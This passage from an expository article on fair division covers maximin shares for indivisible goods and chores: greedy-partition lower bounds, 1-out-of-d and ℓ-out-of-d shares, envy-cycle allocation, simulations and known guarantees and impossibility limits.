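| 2 | 10 | 42 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 14 | 39 | 74% | 86% |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 40% | 89% |

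The ℓ worst of d bundles are worth at most ℓ/d of the total. If d = (ℓ + ½)n is a whole number, this bound equals 2ℓ/(2ℓ + 1) of the proportional share, which approaches the whole share as ℓ grows. But a larger ℓ requires more bundles, and 20 goods cannot fill 14 or 18 bundles evenly. The best choice here is ℓ = 2. All agents must use the same ℓ because the rule about the n best goods, the next n and so on depends on it.

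Hosseini and colleagues also propose thresholds with a proven guarantee. For ℓ > 1, they use an approximation algorithm for bin covering, the problem of filling as many bins as possible to a given level. The procedure gives each agent at least her ℓ-out-of-d′ MMS, where d′ is d + 15d^(2/3) + ℓ, rounded up. For four agents and ℓ = 2, d′ is 82, so each agent is guaranteed only the value of the two worst of 82 bundles, which is zero unless there are more than 80 goods. The greedy thresholds are much better for small groups. By the worst-case theorem, the ℓ smallest greedy bundles are worth more than ¾ · ℓ times the 1-out-of-d MMS.

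### The simulation

Hosseini and colleagues compared the greedy thresholds with 3/4 + 1/(12n) of the MMS, the largest fraction that anyone could then guarantee to every agent. That result comes from *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (2019). They drew whole-number values from three distributions: uniform from 1 to 1,000, uniform from 1,000 to 2,000, and geometric with a mean of 1,000. The number of agents, n, ranged from 4 to 20, and the number of goods from 4n to 80n.

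For each set of goods, the sum of the ℓ smallest greedy bundles out of ⌊(ℓ + ½)n⌋ was compared with 3/4 + 1/(12n) of the proportional share. The results were very similar for all numbers of agents. With ℓ = 1, the greedy sum was generally lower. With ℓ ≥ 2, it was higher once there were about 20 goods per agent, and the gap widened with more goods. Using ℓ times the smallest bundle instead of the sum of the ℓ smallest made almost no difference.

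The comparison favours the fixed fraction on both sides, because the greedy sum is at most the ℓ-out-of-d MMS and the proportional share is at least the MMS. The greedy threshold therefore does promise more wherever it came out ahead, but exact values might reverse the results where it came out behind. With ℓ = 1 the greedy threshold could not have come out ahead, since the worst of 3n/2 bundles is worth at most two thirds of the proportional share. The comparison uses these bounds because exact shares could not be computed on the necessary scale. Integer programming found the exact MMS in reasonable time for four agents and more than 200 goods, but not for much larger groups.

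The simulation compares guarantees, and an algorithm that guarantees 3/4 of the MMS may give agents more. It also uses goods of similar value. Suppose four agents share three houses worth 1,000 each and 100 trinkets worth 1 each. The MMS is 100, because each house can form its own bundle and the trinkets can form the fourth. If the goods are split into ten bundles, at least seven contain no house, so the two worst are together worth at most 28. The guarantee with ℓ = 2 is therefore 28% of the MMS, even though there are more than 25 goods per agent, while the fixed-fraction guarantee is 77%.

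Later results have raised the best fraction for any number of agents to 7/9, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* that the achievable fraction approaches 1 as n grows. With ℓ = 2 and n even, the highest possible threshold is 80% of the proportional share, only slightly more than 7/9. With 20 agents, the two smallest greedy bundles must now average more than 97% of the mean bundle to beat 7/9 of the proportional share, up from at least 94% for the old fraction, and this takes more goods. For four agents, researchers can already guarantee 4/5 of the MMS. The threshold with ℓ = 2 never exceeds 4/5 of the proportional share, so it can beat that guarantee only if the MMS is below the proportional share. It narrowly does for the goods worth 1 to 20, where the threshold is 42 and 4/5 of the MMS is 41.6. A larger ℓ can still beat any fixed fraction below 1 if there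 are enough goods of similar size.

### How few bundles are enough?

The promise is also stronger if a smaller d is enough. Most work on this concerns ℓ = 1. *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proved that d = 4⌈n/3⌉ always works. Its procedure puts two goods in each of n bags, then adds more goods to one bag at a time until an agent without a bag accepts it.

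| Number of bundles | 4 agents | 12 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n − 2 | 6 | 22 | 58 |
| ⌊3n/2⌋ | 6 | 18 | 45 |
| 4⌈n/3⌉ | 8 | 16 | 40 |

For four agents, the newer formula is worse than the older one. Schwerdtfeger (2026) settled that case in *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents*, with a computer-checked proof that d = 5 is enough. No smaller d works, because four agents cannot always all get their ordinary MMS. The proof uses the procedure above, including the rule that every bundle contains exactly one of the four best goods. The hardest part is the first division, when two of the agent's five bundles contain two of those goods each. She then has to split the other three bundles to make up for separating both pairs.

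Akrami and colleagues show that guaranteeing n agents their 1-out-of-d MMS is equivalent to giving n of d agents their full MMS and the others nothing. In a group of 12, the guarantee with d = ⌊3n/2⌋ therefore gives eight agents their full MMS, and the one with d = 4⌈n/3⌉ gives nine.

For large groups, far fewer extra bundles are enough. Ezra and Garbuz proved that d = n + O(√(n log n)) works, so the number of extra bundles becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. Two months later, Feige and Grinberg reduced this to n + O(log² n) in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (2026). Neither result helps small groups, such as a family dividing an estate. With the constants in Ezra and Garbuz's theorem, their d is smaller than 4n/3 only when there are more than about 85,000 agents, and for a million agents it is still about 10% larger than n. It is still unknown whether d = n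 + 1, which Budish proposed, is enough for every n.

Ezra and Garbuz's theorem also covers ℓ > 1. It concerns the AnyPrice share, the value an agent can be sure of buying with a fixed budget whatever the item prices, provided they add up to 1. If the items are divided into d bundles, the ℓ cheapest cost at most ℓ/d together, so an agent with a budget of ℓ/d can always buy a set worth at least her ℓ-out-of-d MMS. The theorem gives every agent her AnyPrice share if the budgets are small enough and add up to slightly less than 1. For any fixed ℓ and large n, a d slightly above ℓn is therefore enough to guarantee every agent her ℓ-out-of-d MMS.

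A small increase in d can still greatly reduce an agent's maximin share. If an agent values n goods at 1 each, her MMS is 1, but her 1-out-of-(n + 1) MMS is 0 because one bundle is empty. Her greedy value also falls from 1 to 0.

### Thresholds from a trial run

An agent can also find her threshold by simulating the procedure that will divide the goods. Hosseini and colleagues do this with a method that fills one bag at a time. It starts each bag with the best remaining good, then adds the other remaining goods, least valuable first, until some agent accepts the bag. Each agent looks for the highest threshold at which n copies of herself would all get a bag. Hosseini and colleagues prove that all n real agents still get an acceptable bag, even though their values and thresholds differ.

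The trial run shows that the agent can divide the goods into n bundles worth at least her threshold, so the threshold is a lower bound on her MMS. It is also at least her 1-out-of-⌈3n/2⌉ MMS. In the authors' own example with three agents and six goods, it compares with the greedy value as follows:

| Values | Trial-run threshold | Greedy value | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
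| 12, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy value is closer to the first agent's MMS, but the procedure can always give everyone the trial-run threshold.

In 1,000 random cases for each combination of 3 to 20 agents and up to 100 goods, agents usually received more than two thirds of their proportional share. A simpler version of the procedure that adds goods from most to least valuable gave them about 5% less on average.

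### What a low threshold costs

Many procedures promise each agent a fraction α of her MMS, but need to know the MMS first. If a procedure uses the greedy value instead, it aims at αL, which may be only

α · (3n − 1)/(4n − 2)

of her MMS. With α = 7/9 and ten agents, the guarantee drops from 78% to 59%. In the example with goods worth 30, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the procedure would aim at about 10.1 rather than 11.7. An agent can work out the loss in her own case, because αL is at least αL/U of her MMS. When L and U nearly coincide, as they do for many random goods, she loses almost nothing.

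The loss disappears almost entirely if the procedure approaches the MMS from above. This requires a procedure that can fail an agent only if her own threshold was higher than her MMS:

1. Set each agent's threshold t to her upper bound U.
2. Run the procedure, aiming at αt for each agent.
3. If an agent gets less than αt, lower her threshold by 1% and run the procedure again.

A failure proves that the agent's threshold was above her MMS, so the threshold never drops below 99% of her MMS. Every agent therefore has at least 0.99α of her MMS when the runs stop. The greedy value is still useful because it limits the number of runs. U is less than 4L/3, so 29 reductions bring a threshold below L, where it cannot exceed the agent's MMS.

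For goods, an upper bound on an agent's share is the ambitious estimate, because the procedure may be unable to give her that much. For chores, the share is a cost, so the ambitious estimate is a lower bound. This is why Huang and Lu looked for simple lower bounds when they designed their faster algorithm for chores, which limits each agent's cost to 5/4 of her share.

When two flatmates share chores of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours, the average is 15 hours and the greedy estimate is 17. A limit of 5/4 of the greedy estimate would allow a flatmate up to 21.25 hours of work, 42% more than her true share of 15. A limit of 5/4 of the average allows only 18.75 hours, and it never exceeds 5/4 of the share because the average never exceeds the share. If a lower bound is so low that some chores don't fit into anyone's bundle, the procedure has to raise it, just as, with goods, it has to lower an upper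 bound that is too high.

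## Can every agent be promised her greedy value?

An agent computes her greedy value from her own values alone, as if all the other agents shared them. If they did, each agent could receive one bundle from the same greedy division, and everyone would get at least her greedy value. When agents' values differ, their greedy divisions differ too, and two agents may need the same good to complete their bundles.

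### Two agents

With two agents, each can always be guaranteed her greedy value. One agent divides the goods into two bundles with the greedy algorithm, using her own values, and the other chooses a bundle. The divider gets the remaining bundle, which is worth at least her greedy value. The chooser gets at least half of the total by her own values, and neither her MMS nor her greedy value can exceed half.

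Suppose Ann and Beth share seven goods:

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Greedy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Beth | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Ann's greedy bundles are {5, 3, 2} and {3, 3, 2, 2}, each worth 10 to her. Beth values them at 10 and 8, so she takes the first, and each agent gets a bundle she values at 10.

Cut-and-choose also works with partitioning algorithms other than greedy. Babaioff and Feige use it to deliver a share that is within any chosen fraction ε of the MMS and can be computed in polynomial time for fixed ε. The idea also extends to larger groups in which all agents but one have the same valuation. The agent who differs chooses first from the greedy partition based on the others' valuation, and her favourite bundle is worth at least her proportional share.

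### Three or more agents

Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang showed that with three or more agents, it is not always possible to give everyone her full MMS. Gupta and Seetharaman describe how the construction works with five agents. It arranges 19 goods in a five-by-five table, leaving six cells empty, so that every row and column has the same sum. The only divisions that give all five bundles at least this sum are the rows and the columns. Small changes to the values then create two kinds of agent. To an agent of the first kind, every row is still worth her MMS, but among the columns only the last one is. Two such agents therefore cannot both accept the division into columns, and agents of the other kind rule out the division into rows.

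Feige, Sapir and Tauber built an example with three agents and nine goods in which every allocation leaves some agent with at most 39/40 of her maximin share, as *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (2026) describes.

No published result seems to establish whether three or more agents can always all get their greedy values. The results above don't settle this, because an agent's greedy value may be well below her MMS. An example in which every allocation gives some agent at most 39/40 of her MMS would show that they can't if every agent's greedy value in it were more than 39/40 of her MMS. The greedy algorithm would have to find a nearly optimal division for each agent, and those divisions would have to conflict with each other.

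A partial answer for three agents follows from a lemma of Babaioff and Feige. Each agent divides the goods into three bundles, and her share is the value to her of the worst one. If, for every pair of agents, some bundle of one has no good in common with some bundle of the other, then some allocation gives all three their shares.

To prove this, call a bundle acceptable to an agent if it is worth at least her share. In any division into three bundles, each agent finds at least one acceptable, because the average bundle is worth at least her share.

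1. Consider one agent's division. If the other two can take different acceptable bundles from it, they do so, and she keeps the third. Otherwise they both accept only one bundle, and it is the same one. Call it the popular bundle of that division.
2. Suppose a bundle B from Ann's division and a bundle C from Beth's have no good in common, and C is not popular. Give C to Beth. The goods in C all come from Ann's other two bundles and are worth less than her share to her. She can therefore divide the remaining goods into B and a second acceptable bundle. The third agent does not accept C either, so the remaining goods are worth more than twice her share to her. She chooses one of Ann's two bundles, and everyone is satisfied. If B is the one that is not popular, Ann and Beth swap roles.
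3. The only case left is that all three divisions have a popular bundle and no two of these overlap. Each agent then takes the popular bundle of another agent's division, and any leftover goods can go to anyone.

Greedy divisions satisfy the lemma's condition whenever there are at most nine goods. We can assume, for a reason given below, that all agents rank the goods in the same order. For every agent, the greedy algorithm then puts goods 1, 2 and 3 in separate bundles and adds good 4 to the bundle with good 3. If every bundle of one agent overlapped with every bundle of another, each of the nine pairs of bundles would share at least one good. Since the same pair shares both goods 3 and 4, this would take at least ten goods.

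Three agents who share up to nine goods can therefore always get their greedy values, even in the 39/40 example, where they cannot all get their MMS. With ten goods, the count no longer rules out a full set of overlaps.

### Giving each good to an agent nobody envies

A natural version of the greedy algorithm for different agents gives each good to someone who, in everyone else's view, does not already have too much. Barman and Krishnamurthy analyse such a method in *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division*.

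They first replace the goods with ranks to get an ordered instance, as in the procedure of Hosseini and colleagues. This leaves no agent worse off, because only j − 1 goods are gone when the owner of rank j picks a real good, so at least one of her j favourites is left. An agent's MMS and greedy value don't change, because they depend only on her sorted list of values.

The algorithm then hands out the ranked goods from best to worst:

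1. Give the next good to an agent whom nobody envies.
2. If the agents' envy now forms a cycle, in which Ann envies Beth, Beth envies a third agent and so on back to Ann, let each of them take the bundle she envies. Repeat until no cycle is left.

Every exchange reduces the number of pairs in which one agent envies another, so step 2 ends. When there is no cycle, somebody is free of envy, and step 1 can continue.

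With identical valuations, this is the greedy algorithm. With different valuations, an agent may get less than her greedy value, as with Ann and Beth's seven goods. Suppose Beth gets good 1 and Ann gets goods 2 and 3. Neither envies the other, since Ann values her own bundle at 6 and Beth's at 5, and Beth values both at 6. The algorithm may therefore give good 4 to Ann, although the greedy algorithm run on Ann's valuation would have put it with good 1. Beth now envies Ann, and Ann does not envy Beth until the last good is allocated, so goods 5, 6 and 7 go to Beth. Ann finishes with 9, one less than her greedy value, and values Beth's bundle at 11.

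### How much each agent is sure to get

Barman and Krishnamurthy prove that every agent gets at least 2n/(3n − 1) of her MMS. Let a be the value of Ann's final bundle to her. Her value never falls during the run, because she only exchanges her bundle for one she prefers. Whenever a bundle receives a good, Ann doesn't envy its owner. So every final bundle, without its last good, is worth at most a to her.

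A good is large if it is worth more than a/2 to Ann. A bundle with two goods never receives a large third one, because the first two would together be worth more than a. So each bundle has at most two large goods. The large goods form the folded division from Graham's proof, since the agent with the least valuable single good envies everyone with a more valuable one.

A bundle that contains a good that isn't large is worth at most 3a/2, because its last good is worth at most a/2. Let ℓ be the number of bundles, other than Ann's, with only large goods. These may be worth much more, but the folded division spreads the large goods as evenly as possible. Barman and Krishnamurthy show this by exchanges that turn any other division of these goods into the folded one without ever making it less even. In Ann's best division, some ℓ bundles are therefore together worth at least as much as these ℓ.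 The other n − ℓ bundles in her best division can be worth no more than what remains in the algorithm's division:

(n − ℓ) · MMS ≤ a + (n − ℓ − 1) · 3a/2.

So a is at least 2(n − ℓ)/(3(n − ℓ) − 1) of her MMS, and this fraction is smallest when ℓ is zero.

The higher fraction for identical agents, (3n − 1)/(4n − 2), depends on every good going to the smallest bundle. With different agents, a good goes to a bundle that Ann does not envy, but this may not be the bundle she values least.

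*Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* gives a sharper guarantee for the same algorithm. Every agent gets at least the smaller of 3/4 of her AnyPrice share and 2n/(3n − 1) of her truncated proportional share. The AnyPrice share is never below the MMS, so an agent gets at least 3/4 of her MMS if her truncated proportional share is at least 9/8 of her MMS.

The fraction 2n/(3n − 1) also holds when the number of goods each agent gets must fall between a lower and an upper limit. An agent's MMS is then calculated using only divisions that meet these limits. *Maximin Shares with Lower Quotas* (Kinoshita and Igarashi, 2026) gives the example of a company that assigns employees to projects, each of which needs a minimum number of staff.

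### Why chores lose nothing

For chores, the algorithm takes the chores from most to least costly and gives each one to an agent who envies nobody. Barman and Krishnamurthy prove that no agent's cost exceeds (4n − 1)/(3n) times her MMS, which is Graham's factor for identical agents. Huang and Segal-Halevi point out that the corresponding factor for goods is worse than it is for identical agents.

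Chores differ from goods because the argument for chores only has to bound Ann's own bundle. Just before Ann receives her last chore, she envies nobody, so her bundle is the least costly in her view. Graham's inequality for the largest bundle needs only this, and later exchanges can only reduce her cost. The rest of his proof uses only her own costs. With goods, Ann may get too little because the other bundles grow too large, and their growth depends on what the other agents envy.

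Under quotas this advantage disappears. Kinoshita and Igarashi's factor for chores is (3n − 1)/(2n), which approaches 3/2 rather than 4/3.

### What a promised share should satisfy

Babaioff and Feige treat a share as a contract between an agent and whoever divides the goods, with three requirements. The divider must be able to honour all the contracts at once, whatever the agents' valuations. Both sides must be able to compute the share in polynomial time. An agent must not be able to improve her guarantee by misreporting her values.

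With three or more agents, the MMS passes only the last test. No share that passes the first test can exceed the MMS, since all agents might have the same valuation. It may be possible to give every agent a fixed fraction of her MMS, but such a share can reward misreporting. The greedy value is easy to compute. It is also monotone, which the third test requires, but monotonicity does not guarantee honesty. Whether the greedy value passes the first test is the open question above.

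Babaioff and Feige construct a share that passes all three. It is the largest value the worst bundle can have when the goods are divided in a restricted way. Each bundle combines a run of consecutive goods from the top of the agent's ranking with a run from the bottom. The bundles are nested like brackets, so the one with her best good also gets her least valuable goods. Only the last three bundles may start with more than one top good. This nested share is at least 2n/(3n − 1) of the MMS, and at least 4/5 of it for up to four agents.

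Neither the nested share nor the greedy value is always larger:

| Agents | Goods | Nested share | Greedy value | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the nested division can put the two 5s together, which the greedy algorithm never does. In the second row, the greedy algorithm builds two bundles each containing 3 and 2, and two each containing 2, 2 and 1, which do not fit the bracket pattern. The greedy value has the better proven worst-case fraction for five or more agents, so proving that it passes the other two tests would be an improvement.

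No single deliverable share can be the best for every agent. For any valuation, there is an order of turns that gives an agent with that valuation at least her MMS, whatever her place in the order. The share based on that order is deliverable, because a procedure can always let agents pick goods in a fixed order. A deliverable share at least as large as all of these would equal or exceed the MMS for every valuation, which is impossible. By the same idea, agents whose greedy algorithms group the same ranks together can all get their greedy values, even if their numerical values for the goods differ, by picking in the order that this common grouping prescribes.

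Babaioff and Feige also warn about shares defined as the worst bundle an algorithm produces when all agents are identical. They see no reason to assume that each agent gets at least as much when the algorithm runs on the real agents. The greedy value is such a share for the envy-cycle algorithm, and Ann's loss of one unit shows that the assumption can fail.

Huang and Segal-Halevi give a similar example with 15 chores and four agents, three of whom have identical costs. If everyone shared any one agent's costs, first-fit decreasing would fit all the chores into four bundles costing at most 75 each. With the agents' actual costs, the fourth agent takes a first bundle that costs her 75 but would cost the others 77. This disrupts the packing that the other three would have used, and one chore is left over. All four agents could still stay within 75 if the other three divided the chores into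 four bundles and the fourth chose first.

### The best guarantees for the MMS

The greedy value never exceeds the MMS, so a procedure that guarantees an agent some fraction of her MMS also guarantees her that fraction of her greedy value. She gets her entire greedy value if her greedy ratio is at most that fraction.

*Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) raised the fraction for any number of agents to 10/13. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) raised it to 7/9 and verified the proof in Lean. Its algorithm fills one bundle at a time, trying two goods, then three, and then adding more until some agent accepts. An agent whose target is at most her MMS gets 7/9 of that target, whatever targets the others have.

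The algorithm lowers each agent's target toward her MMS, like the earlier procedure with 1% steps, but it chooses its steps so that no target falls below the MMS. The number of steps is polynomial, but the proven running time is of order n⁷m⁵, which is 10¹⁷ for ten agents and 100 goods.

The table compares the guarantees as fractions of the MMS. The last column contains the limits set by known counterexamples.

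| Agents | Envy cycles | Lowest greedy ratio | Best guarantee | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.786 | 0.800 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.690 | 0.763 | 0.778 | 0.9999 |

For three agents, the best guarantee is 11/12 of the maximin share, so if they cannot all get their greedy values, at least one of them must have a greedy ratio above 11/12. For five agents, the lowest possible greedy ratio is 7/9, so a guarantee of 7/9 secures an agent's entire greedy value only when her ratio is at that minimum. The same is true of 10/13 for seven agents. If the greedy algorithm finds a best division for an agent, her greedy value equals her maximin share, and with five or more agents she can count on only 7/9 of it.

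Heidari and colleagues also list the case of at most n + 5 goods, where everyone can get her full MMS, and therefore her greedy value. Barman and Krishnamurthy cite a result of Kurokawa and colleagues that the same is true with high probability when the values are random.

Lin and colleagues proved in November 2026, and Feige and Grinberg proved independently, that the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 as the group grows. For any fixed ε, everyone in a large enough group can therefore get at least a 1 − ε fraction of her greedy value, and all of it if her greedy ratio is at most 1 − ε.

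Lin and colleagues' proof starts by letting each agent split her claim among many bundles that are worth nearly her MMS. Since all agents rank the goods alike, any of the first j goods can satisfy a claim on good j. If the claims leave enough room throughout the ranking, nearly all agents can get one of their bundles each, and the leftover goods are enough for the rest. If the claims don't leave enough room, almost every agent has nearly all her value in the same set of individually valuable goods. Each of her bundles then contains only a few of these goods, and agents with similar values can take bundles from one agent's division.

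This result is useful only for very large groups. The proven bound on the shortfall is a constant times (log log n / log n)^(1/8). Even without the constant, this is about 0.8 for a million agents, so 7/9 remains the better guarantee at that size.

Ezra and Garbuz showed that, for large n, no procedure can guarantee more than 1 − c/(log n)² of the MMS, for some constant c > 0. Their four-agent example gives the limit of 20/21 in the table. None of these limits rules out a procedure that always gives every agent her greedy value, because it would guarantee a fraction (3n − 1)/(4n − 2) of the MMS, which is below all of them.

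### Deciding a particular case

Even if some groups of agents can't all be promised their greedy values, a particular group may want to know whether it can. For the MMS, the corresponding question is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. Gupta and Seetharaman proved that deciding whether an allocation can give everyone her MMS is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, even for five agents. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to NP questions. For three agents, they proved that the problem is co-NP-hard.

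Much of the difficulty with maximin shares is that they are hard to compute, so even a finished allocation is hard to check against them. With greedy values, anyone can check an allocation by adding up the value of each agent's bundle and comparing it with her greedy value, so deciding whether a suitable allocation exists is in NP. Finding one may still take a long search.
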